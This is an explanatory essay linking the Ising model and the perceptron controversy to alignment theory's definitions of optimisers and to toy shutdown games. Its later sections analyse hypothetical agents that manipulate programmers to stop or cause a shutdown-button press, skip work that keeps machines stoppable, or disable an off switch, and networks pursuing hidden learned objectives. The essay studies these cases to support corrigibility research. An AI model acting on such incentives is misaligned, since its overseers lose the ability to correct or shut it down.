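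Ising's wording also became firmer. In his thesis, he wrote only that the negative result can be expected to hold for a spatial model. In the published paper of 1925, as *Schottky's forgotten step to the Ising model* (2022) points out, he wrote that the result "also extends to the three-dimensional model".

### Peierls's argument

Rudolf Peierls showed in 1936 that the model does stay magnetised in two dimensions. On a square grid, the boundary around a region of reversed spins is a closed line. If it is L units long, it separates L pairs of neighbours and costs 2JL. A line drawn along the grid can go straight on, left or right at each step, so there are at most about 3^L shapes for a boundary of length L that starts at a given point. The entropy is thus at most about kL ln 3, and the change in free energy is at least about

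L(2J − kT ln 3).

When kT is below 2J/ln 3, or about 1.82J, this is positive and grows with L. Small islands of reversed spins still appear everywhere, but large ones are extremely rare.

A modern version of the argument turns this into a proof. It fixes all the spins on the outer edge of the grid to point up and considers a spin at the centre, which can point down only if some closed boundary surrounds it. A surrounding boundary of length L must cross the row to the right of the spin at one of at most L/2 places and can continue in at most three directions at each later step, so there are at most (L/2) × 3^(L−1) such boundaries. Each has probability at most e^(−2JL/kT). Adding these bounds over all possible lengths (4, 6, 8 and so on) gives a total below one half when kT is less than about 1.38J. The central spin is then more likely to point up than down, however far away the edge is. In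 a long chain, the influence of the ends dies out.

Peierls's own proof compared areas instead, and it had a flaw that Robert Griffiths fixed in 1964. The conclusion also holds in three dimensions, because a solid is a stack of layers like Peierls's grid, with extra links that favour agreement.

In 1941 Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier used a symmetry between high and low temperatures to find where the order disappears on the square grid: kT = 2J/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.27J. Lars Onsager published the full solution with no external field in 1944 and confirmed that the transition is real. The exact results also show how well two approximate theories did, Weiss's and one that Hans Bethe published in 1935.

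| Theory | kT at which order disappears: chain | Square grid |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss's average field | 2J | 4J |
| Bethe's approximation | 0 | 2.88J |
| Exact solution | 0 | 2.27J |

Weiss's method wrongly predicts that the chain is magnetised, so Ising's result is a valid counterexample to the view that the method works in every dimension. This holds whether or not the chain resembles iron, but the chain would have to resemble iron to show that forces between neighbours cannot explain iron's magnetism.

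### How far the mistake misled physicists

Few physicists seem to have accepted Ising's extension to three dimensions. Karl Herzfeld objected the same year that the three-dimensional result still needed a proof. Werner Heisenberg mentioned the negative result for the chain in his 1928 paper introducing a quantum theory of ferromagnetism. In a letter to Wolfgang Pauli that year, he suggested that Ising would have found ferromagnetism with enough neighbours per spin. Pauli said at the 1930 Solvay conference that a three-dimensional version of Ising's theory would very likely produce it.

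Some physicists who doubted the conclusion still did not identify why the chain loses its magnetisation. John Van Vleck supposed in 1932 that Ising's model failed because its spins have only two directions, but Peierls's proof shows that two are enough. Heisenberg's emphasis on the number of neighbours was closer, since sites have more neighbours in higher dimensions, but that number alone does not determine whether a model stays magnetised. If every spin in a chain interacts with the ten nearest spins, each boundary still takes a fixed amount of energy, so the chain loses its magnetisation. A chain can stay magnetised only if the interaction reaches across all distances and weakens slowly enough, in which case the energy of a boundary grows with the length of the chain.

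Heisenberg's theory seemed more realistic, and de Oliveira remarks that one might have expected physicists to forget Ising's model. It came back through research on how atoms arrange themselves in alloys and how gases stick to surfaces. Researchers in these fields invented equivalent models, some of them without citing Ising, and Peierls noticed the equivalence in 1936. The mistake disappointed Lenz and Ising, but there is little evidence that it delayed the physics of magnets for long.

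The episode is almost forgotten because the model was later so successful. Liu presents the model as a classic toy model and writes that the simplest version, with interactions between neighbours only, is enough to produce the phase transition. This is true in two or more dimensions, but not for the one-dimensional chain that Ising solved.

### Four inequalities

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify patterns. Rosenblatt (1962) described it as primarily a model of the brain, greatly simplified but at least "analyzable". The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable number, called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt proved that if some choice of weights performs a task correctly, the training procedure will find one that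 does after a finite number of corrections.

For some tasks no such choice exists. The best-known is "exclusive or", or XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The four possible inputs require:

1. neither input on: 0 ≤ *t*
2. only the first on: *a* > *t*
3. only the second on: *b* > *t*
4. both on: *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

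Adding the second and third gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*, which contradicts the fourth. Training therefore cannot find values of *a*, *b* and *t* that meet all the conditions.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit adds the two inputs and switches on when the sum exceeds 1.5, which happens only if both are on. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts 2 if the hidden unit is on, and switches on if the result exceeds 0.5.

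| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

All of this was already known by 1969. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) cites a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. Hawkins noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had a general way to train them.

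### What Minsky and Papert proved

Rosenblatt's machines had a layer of "association units" between the grid of input points, called the retina, and the output. Each association unit responded to some of the points through fixed connections, and training changed only the weights from these units to the output. An association unit connected to both inputs can serve as the hidden unit above, so XOR is easy for such a machine. The main results of *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) instead concern how many points a unit has to respond to. Minsky and Papert called the largest number of points that any unit responds to the *order* of the perceptron, and they thought this design was worthwhile only if the order could stay small as the retina grew.

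The order cannot stay small for *parity*, the task of deciding whether the number of lit points is odd, which for two points is the same as XOR. Suppose a perceptron of order *k* computes parity on *n* points. Rearranging the points does not change how many are lit, so the perceptron's score is on the correct side of the threshold for every rearrangement, and so is the average of these scores. This average depends only on *m*, the number of lit points. Because each unit depends on at most *k* points, the average is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. As *m* goes from 0 to *n*, the correct answer changes *n* times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold at least *n* times. A polynomial of degree at most *k* can do so at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*, and some unit must depend on the whole retina.

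This result applied to real machines. Rosenblatt's Mark I had 400 input points, and each association unit could connect to at most 40 of them, so no setting of the machine's weights could have computed parity.

The other famous task is *connectedness*, which means telling whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert considered perceptrons whose units each see only a small circular patch of the retina. An example figure has three long horizontal bars, one above another, with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If both links go to the same outer bar, the other outer bar is left separate, so the figure is in one piece only when the links go to different bars.

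Let *s* be the perceptron's score when both links go to the top. Moving the left link down changes the score by *p*, and moving the right link down changes it by *q*. If the bars are long enough, no unit takes input from both ends, so moving both links changes the score by exactly *p* + *q*. To classify all four figures correctly, the perceptron must satisfy *s* ≤ *t*, *s* + *p* > *t*, *s* + *q* > *t* and *s* + *p* + *q* ≤ *t*. The first two inequalities imply that *p* is positive, so the third implies that *s* + *p* + *q* > *t*, which contradicts the fourth. This is the XOR argument applied to a task that a vision system might have to perform.

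Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, or whether a complicated tangle is in one piece. This is a fair answer if the perceptron is a model of human perception, but it is less helpful to an engineer, because Minsky and Papert showed that ordinary computer programs perform both tasks easily. Rosenblatt had already listed separating a figure from its background among the perceptron's most baffling problems.

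### From a theorem to a verdict

Minsky and Papert's theorems do not cover networks in which training also changes the earlier layers. They offered only an opinion about such networks. They saw no reason why the perceptron's virtues should carry over to a many-layered version, and reported "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem.

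In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues reported success with back-propagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how each weight in each layer should change. Today's language models are many-layered networks trained this way. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the "sterile" remark "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That seems harsh for a hunch that Minsky and Papert invited others to refute, although they did not treat it as a passing remark. In a 1971 report for funding agencies, they wrote that they believed one kind of network with a hidden layer could do little more than a low-order perceptron, but admitted that almost nothing was known about it. In the 1988 edition of their book, they maintained that little of significance had changed since 1969.

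Many readers drew the still broader conclusion that the book had shown the whole approach to be hopeless. In the popular story, this ended neural network research for more than a decade. Lehigh University's library exhibit page *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry* mentions the XOR problem and says Minsky and Papert's criticism made the field temporarily unpopular. Papert told a version of the story as a fairy tale in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. Two sisters, one who builds models of the brain and one who writes programs, compete for money from "Lord DARPA", who stands for the US military research agency. The sister who writes programs sends Minsky and Papert to kill the other, as the huntsman was sent to kill Snow White.

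The dates do not fit this story well. Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that two of the three leading American groups had given up neural networks by about 1966. Bernard Widrow said his group at Stanford had tried to train networks with several layers "and tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Meanwhile, it was having great success with single adaptive units, which could cancel interference in antennas and later echoes on telephone lines. The group at the Stanford Research Institute was running out of funding and ideas. It switched to *symbolic AI*, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, and went on to build the robot Shakey.

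Rosenblatt continued his work, but money was scarce. Marvin Denicoff of the US Office of Naval Research recalled that his office could offer about $40,000 to $50,000, while the Advanced Research Projects Agency (later DARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. According to Denicoff, Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out. The rapid growth of American science funding slowed from about 1965, and Congress then told the military to support only research with a direct military use. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

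These facts do not clear Minsky and Papert entirely. Many of the book's arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, Minsky had advised the Stanford Research Institute, and one of his former students joined its robot project. Minsky later said that the book had stopped papers on perceptrons because it was so thorough that it left students nothing to do.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the book came to count as a proof against neural networks because symbolic AI researchers were establishing their field and needed to justify its position. This explains well why people took a theorem about one layer as a verdict on all networks, which does not follow logically. But the account probably gives too little weight to the technical problem. It starts from the principle that the winner's technical superiority results from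 how a controversy ends and cannot cause that ending. Yet the researchers Olazaran interviewed repeatedly mention that they could not train more than one layer, an obstacle they would have faced even without the book. It is harder to say whether more people would have kept working on that problem if the book had not been published.

In the foreword to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) asks what Minsky and Papert understood that neural network researchers were missing, and may still be missing. Bottou thinks this is a better question than whether the book killed the research, which he considers the wrong one to ask. The book's theorems remain true of any machine that only adds up evidence from small patches.

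### The features that made them solvable

One can build a chain by adding spins at one end, with each new spin depending only on the one before it. Kramers and Wannier gave this as part of the reason the chain is easy to solve. For the same reason, a single disagreement between neighbours separates the two halves, so a boundary adds 2J to the energy however long the chain is. On a grid, each spin also has neighbours to the side, which makes the calculation much harder and means that a large reversed region needs a long boundary that adds a lot of energy. The three-dimensional model, which is closest to a real magnet, still had no exact solution when *The Survival of Ernst Ising and the Struggle to Solve His Model* (2022) appeared.

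The corresponding feature of the perceptron is that training changes only the last layer, which adds up evidence from fixed units. This allowed Rosenblatt to prove that training succeeds whenever a solution exists. It also allowed Minsky and Papert to reduce whole classes of machines to a few inequalities or a polynomial. They acknowledged that their theory needed such limits, writing that "if we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory". When the earlier layers can learn too, a network can develop units for combinations such as "both inputs are on", and the effects of separate inputs no longer simply add up. This also makes training harder, because an error at the output is not enough to determine which of the earlier weights to change.

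The features that made the chain and the single-layer perceptron solvable also made them unrepresentative. The same could be true of the random networks that the Alignment Research Center studies as a solvable first case. But noticing the difference didn't require fully solving the harder system. Peierls found it by counting boundaries, eight years before Onsager's solution, and a network needs only one hidden unit to compute XOR.

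## What counts as an optimiser: bottle caps, livers and trees

Alignment theorists have no agreed definition of "optimiser", although many of their arguments depend on the word. It roughly means a system that pushes the world towards some outcome. Ising, Minsky and Papert, by contrast, could define exactly what their theorems were about.

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan (2018) worries about a developer who uses an optimisation procedure to find a neural network that earns high reward, without knowing that the network picks its actions by how well they score on some other measure. That measure happened to go together with reward during training, but the two may separate in a new situation, and the network may then steer skilfully towards something nobody wanted. Filan would like a definition of an optimiser that people can check against a program's code, so that they can recognise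 such a network before running it.

### Measuring by improbability

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a measure that does not depend on what is inside the system. He ranks all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, counts those at least as good as the one that occurred, and divides by the total. This gives the chance that an outcome picked at random would be at least as good. The optimisation power, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one over that chance.

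Suppose an agent wants as many of ten switches as possible to be on. The switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. If all ten end up on, only one of those settings is at least as good, so the agent scores 10 bits. If nine end up on, eleven settings are at least as good, and the score drops to about 6.5 bits.

Any outcome looks optimised if one chooses the target afterwards. Thirty flips of a fair coin always produce some sequence with a probability of one in 2³⁰, which would count as 30 bits of optimisation if a mind had wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore added two conditions for treating something as an optimiser. Stating its goal and its power must shorten the overall description of what happens, and there must be no better description that leaves out optimisation. A coin that always lands heads is not an optimiser, because "it always lands heads" already describes its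 behaviour completely.

A reader pointed out another gap. If every optimiser in some field would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being an optimiser, however unlikely that result was to happen by luck.

### The cap and the liver

Filan objects to definitions, including Yudkowsky's, under which a system optimises for something to the extent that the outcome is much better than it would be if the system were missing or behaved randomly. A screw-on bottle cap, an example Filan credits to Abram Demski, fits that description. Suppose only one in 1,024 objects of its size would keep the water in at least as well. The cap then scores 10 bits, as many as the agent with the switches, but it is just a rigid object that a designer chose for the job.

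Yudkowsky's last condition excludes the bottle cap, since "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description. Filan concedes this but dislikes the condition, because a program may still be optimising even if someone with its code might be able to predict its every move.

The liver avoids the problem because it has no simple description. Without a liver, a person would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of a change to the liver that would increase their bank balance much. But it still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising the bank balance.

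One reader replied that optimisers produced both the bottle cap (designers) and the liver (evolution), so the definition might correctly identify things "downstream" of an optimiser. Filan answered that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of an optimiser for the number of Holiday Inns.

The definition also misses some things that are optimising, as Filan showed in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined people who act by their own choice, although a hidden mechanism would have forced them to do the same thing if they had chosen otherwise. Similarly, a planning program with an equally good backup makes no difference to the result, because the backup would have achieved it anyway. The program therefore scores zero under the definition, even though it is optimising.

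### Search inside the system

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, followed Filan's suggestion to look inside the system. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The bottle cap and the liver don't do this, and neither do most plants, which on this account follow rules that evolution selected. A program that compares plans does search, and so does the training procedure that adjusts a network's weights. If training produces a network that also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a *mesa-optimiser*.

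This looks like what Lakatos called monster-barring, because it redraws the definition to exclude the bottle cap. But the new condition also supports an argument. Suppose a network learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and both produce the same behaviour in training. If it learned to look for red things and plans its route by that objective, it may competently head for some other red object in a maze with blue doors. The same argument does not apply to a bottle cap. Adding the feature that an argument needs to the definition is close to lemma incorporation, except that there was no proof to repair. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume search is enough to produce coherent objectives, and that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

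An optimiser may not need to search. A program can minimise (*x* − 3)² by differentiating it and solving 2(*x* − 3) = 0, which gives the best answer without comparing any candidates. Hubinger and colleagues also treat evolution as an optimiser, although no part of nature contains an explicit representation of genetic fitness. They call the comparison an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny, and *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* uses their own definition to urge more care with it. A blog post, *Optimisation*, distinguishes behaviour guided towards an outcome by predictions from behaviour selected because it produces that outcome. Bacteria that develop resistance to antibiotics are an example of selection.

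Recent work makes it possible to test part of the 2019 definition on language models. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind these models, that searches a graph of linked points by following one path and backing up when it fails. With *k* layers, it can look ahead 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps, which is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. Training can reach this construction, given suitable examples of written-out reasoning. So ordinary training can produce search, at least in a small artificial task, though the aim of the search comes from the problem rather than the network.

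*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that how far ahead a trained language model plans depends on the task, and that models retain information about correct continuations they do not use. This is some evidence that models keep track of alternatives, but it does not show that they rank those alternatives by an objective.

### A tendency to return

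In 2020 Alex Flint again defined optimisation by behaviour, this time the behaviour of a whole system over time. Flint's *optimising system* tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

A program that computes the square root of 2 is a good example of an optimiser. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly moves it a little way down the slope of (*x*² − 2)². With a step size of 0.05, the guesses go 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and on towards 1.414. If someone overwrites 1.393 with 1.7 while the program is running, the next guess is 1.397, and the program still reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed its data this way.

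The bottle cap fails this test. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the set of starting points, and a drop that gets out has no tendency to return. A tree passes because it grows to full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump. Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is an optimiser. A person trying to earn money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system, but asking whether the liver does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

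This is mostly concept stretching. Trees now count as optimisers. So does a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, though Flint considers it a weak case because most kinds of disturbance would change where it ends up. A metal bar that is hot at one end also seems to count, since it settles to an even temperature from almost any starting state. Dovetail, a group that studies the foundations of agency, calls such cases "boring" optimisation on its wiki page *Defining optimization*. The definition may also exclude too much. A machine that guards a chess position but gives up once someone moves a piece does not count, for the same reason that the bottle cap does not.

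### Would it act differently in a different world?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that Flint's definition leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as any agent could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

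The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter reverses the odds for the cheese and the mouse can learn this from repeated trials, it will start heading left. It will also change direction if the ice gets so bad that it usually slips the wrong way. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops reacting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

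The liver fails this test for income. If sick pay became more generous than wages, the liver would go on working as before.

Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it does not adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most networks trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward), because their policies are frozen after training. They count only the training process and the network together as an agent. This is a drawback for AI, since Filan's worry was about the network on its own. It matters less for current language models, many of which can adapt without retraining when the prompt tells them that two buttons have swapped functions.

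Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure can identify agents and their goals from experiments, under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes. Another excludes cases such as separate agents with a shared goal. If a human and a robot share a goal, the procedure wrongly merges them into a single agent. Leaving such cases outside the theorem is exception-barring. Their definition of an agent is closer to lemma incorporation, because it requires an agent's behaviour to depend on the consequences of that behaviour, and the rock's does not.

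### From a yes or no to a score

The procedure requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms". In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that it classifies the same mouse as an agent with these labels but not without them. They replace the yes-or-no classification with a score. The better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it optimises some utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), the more goal-directed the system is towards that function.

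Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can see it moves towards it 80% of the time. Someone who predicts the mouse's move at random gives each direction a probability of ½, so the average logarithm of the probability given to the actual move is ln ½ = −0.69. Someone who assumes the mouse is an imperfect cheese-seeker gives the side with the cheese a probability of 0.8, and the average becomes 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit. A mouse that always turns left scores zero, although it gets the cheese half the time.

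As with Yudkowsky's measure, easy targets provide less evidence. In a small grid world, the score of the best policy for reaching the goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when the goal grew from one square to three.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps with the liver example. If the liver affects income only through health, and nothing else connects the liver to income, its score for health is at least as high as its score for income. This is because any way of valuing income can be turned into a way of valuing health, by giving each state of health the average value of the income that follows from it. Every possible behaviour of the liver then has the same expected value under both goals, so the health goal predicts the liver's behaviour at least as well as the income goal does. One of Filan's readers had already suggested that a good definition would recognise this kind of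 mediation.

The bottle cap is harder to exclude. A system with only one possible behaviour always scores zero, but if the modeller gives the cap two possible states, sealed and leaking, then always being sealed is the single best behaviour for keeping water in. The cap then scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables, and they treat it as a measure of evidence. They suggest that tests in altered environments, like those of Kenton and colleagues, might separate real goals from accidental ones.

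Replacing the disputed category "optimiser" with a score resembles the step from Euler's formula to the Euler characteristic. However, the score changes with the choice of variables, while the Euler characteristic of a surface is the same however one divides the surface into faces.

### Attacks and tests since 2025

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of their counterexamples do little to support this. In one, a mouse is in a maze without cheese, and in another, it will end up in a black hole whichever way it turns. Wandering at random is as good as any other strategy in both cases, so assuming the mouse has the goal predicts its behaviour no better than assuming it acts at random, and its score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that every behaviour then gets the highest available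 score, but this is harmless if zero means "no evidence".

Their question about how precisely to specify a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Someone who wins a tennis match may have wanted just to win, or to win by a certain margin. The observed behaviour fits all these goals, just as the behaviour in the maze with red doors fitted two. Safety depends on what the system would do in situations where the possible goals lead to different actions.

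Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses its abilities in pursuit of a goal that someone has given it. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring the blocks with an unreliable instrument. A tower of two random blocks was 15 cm tall on average. A model that built a 16 cm tower when its measuring skill would have let it reach 17 cm would score 0.5. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took fewer measurements than when measuring was their only task, and encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat.

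Unlike the earlier definitions, this formula separates lack of effort from lack of skill. The score is undefined for a bottle cap with only one possible behaviour, because all three results are equal and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The formula also requires a known goal, so it cannot by itself reveal the hidden goal that Filan was worried about. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with the wrong internal goal may behave well when that serves its purpose, and therefore tests behaviour and also examines the model's internal states.

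### Did the definitions lead anywhere?

The table applies each definition to the same three objects.

| Definition | Cap, keeping water in | Liver, raising income | Tree, growing to full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better result than without it | yes | yes | yes |
| Internal search | no | no | no |
| Return to a target | no | question rejected | yes |
| Adapts if its effects change | no | no | only together with evolution |
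| Predictable from a goal | depends on the variables | no more than for health | depends on the variables |

One can read the table as evidence that theorists have only moved the boundary between optimisers and other systems. Filan wrote in a later review that, as far as he knew, nobody had found a definition that identifies optimisers by their mechanism and avoids the counterexamples. The vocabulary is still growing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria, includes a scale for "purpose" that runs from purely reactive behaviour to self-directed agency. *Active Inference* (2026) argues that autonomy and goal-directedness cannot serve all the purposes for which people want the concept of agency. Much of alignment theory doesn't use a definition. For instance, work on agents that accept shutdown usually starts by assuming an agent with given preferences.

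Information was a vague idea until Claude Shannon found ways to measure it. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott (2023) asks whether something similar could happen to optimisation. So far the best case for progress comes from the idea that an agent adapts when the effects of its actions change.

Kenton and colleagues used the adaptation test to correct an earlier safety analysis of a system that recommends content. The system earns reward for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not for real clicks, so researchers had concluded that it had no incentive to manipulate the user's opinions. But if developers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions, and therefore the policy that training produces. By this test, the system is then influencing people in a goal-directed way.

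The same idea supports a later theorem. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) reconstruct the probabilities that govern an environment from the points at which an optimal agent changes its decision. In the example of the mouse on the ice, suppose the cheese is normally on the right with probability 0.9, but an observer does not know this. The observer puts the cheese on the left in a fraction *r* of trials. A mouse that has learned the new odds switches to the left when 0.9 × (1 − *r*) falls below ½, which happens when *r* passes 4/9. The observer can calculate the original 0.9 from this switching point. An agent that adapts correctly to enough such changes must therefore have learned how its environment works.

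These results show that at least one of the repairs did more than exclude the bottle cap. But the results concern agents that respond optimally, and they do not yet provide the test Filan asked for, which would find a hidden objective in a network's code before anyone runs it.

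## The shutdown button: small games that test a definition

Theorists who study shutdown take an agent's preferences as given, add an off switch, and calculate what the agent would do. These games test a definition of *corrigibility*. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents normally have reasons to resist. Almost any goal gives an agent such reasons, because the agent can do little to achieve that goal after being switched off or given a different one.

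Most of this group worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. They studied shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction. They described their model as a toy for learning how to avoid dangerous incentives, and did not expect anyone to attach the button to a real machine.

### Three steps and two utility functions

The model has three steps. The agent acts, then sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, then acts again. Two utility functions score the result. *N*, for normal operation, is the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to write down their goals. *S* rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them so that the agent:

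1. shuts down after a press;
2. has no incentive to prevent a press;
3. has no incentive to cause one;
4. builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise maximises *N*.

The obvious combination uses *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* if somebody does. Suppose the agent scores 10 on *N* for its normal work, scores *c* on *S* for shutting down after a press, and expects a press with probability 0.5. By giving up one point from its normal work, it can manipulate the programmers to change that probability to 0.1 or 0.9. If *c* is 0, lowering the probability of a press gives an expected score of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1.

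| Score for shutting down (*c*) | Leave the button alone | Hinder the press | Encourage the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent interferes to stay on if *c* is too low, and to get itself switched off if *c* is too high. A high *c* may be more dangerous, since an agent that cannot reach the button might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it. Leaving the button alone is the agent's best option only if *c* is between 7.75 and 10.25, and this range shrinks towards 10 as the agent loses less by manipulating. Even 10 can stop working. If the agent wins a lottery and can now achieve much more by continuing, it again has a reason to prevent the press.

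### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a person watching an AI with a finger on a detonator. A capable AI would simply try to take control of the explosives or the person, unless it was somehow indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues apply this idea to the button by adding a compensation *f* to the shutdown score:

*f* = E[*N* | no press] − E[*S* | press]

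E is the expected value given the agent's first action. If the agent expects 10 from *N* without a press and 3 from *S* after one, *f* is 7 and both cases are worth 10. If it instead expects 50 from *N*, *f* rises to 47. The agent therefore never gives up any *N* just to change the probability of a press. After a press, the second action cannot change *f*, so the agent maximises *S* and shuts down.

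Before the press, however, this agent acts exactly like one that maximises *N* and believes that nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues describe two cases in which this goes wrong.

In one example, the agent is writing software for heavy construction machines, and making the machines stop when someone presses the button takes a little extra work. Suppose this work lowers *N* from 10 to 9.99, while machines that keep running after a press lower *S* by 100. The agent still skips the work, because the compensation rises to cover the damage and the agent compares only 10 with 9.99.

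In the other, *N* is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected *N* without a press is 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent builds the arm, although this does not make heads more likely.

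The coin example looks fixable. Soares and colleagues suggest some form of counterfactual reasoning. One version would base the compensation on what the agent would have got in the situation where the press happens, had there been no press. After tails, that amount is zero, so the arm no longer gains anything.

The construction machines are a harder problem. An agent that purely maximises *N* until someone presses the button will not give up even 0.01 to keep its machines stoppable, so the fourth requirement conflicts with the fifth. This makes the example a counterexample to the list of requirements as well as to the formula. Someone has to decide how much an agent should give up to remain correctable. There should be a limit, because otherwise the agent might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

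### A robot that asks first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changes the agent's goal instead. The robot wants whatever is best for a particular human but is unsure what that is. It is considering one action and has three options: bypass the off switch and act, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. Being off is worth 0.

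Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A human who knows the true value and never makes a mistake would allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot prefers to leave the switch working because the human's decision depends on the action's true value, which the robot does not know.

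Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*,

which falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when *e* reaches 0.4. This is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. With equal stakes like these, a robot that leans towards acting should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good loses its reason to wait once the human errs one time in a hundred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch.

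Their main theorem is that waiting is strictly the best option when the human is rational and the robot's belief leaves open both good and bad outcomes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

A robot that is too unsure of what people want is not much use to them. The result also depends on the human's decision being the robot's only source of information. If it had another, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

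### Wrong beliefs and missing information

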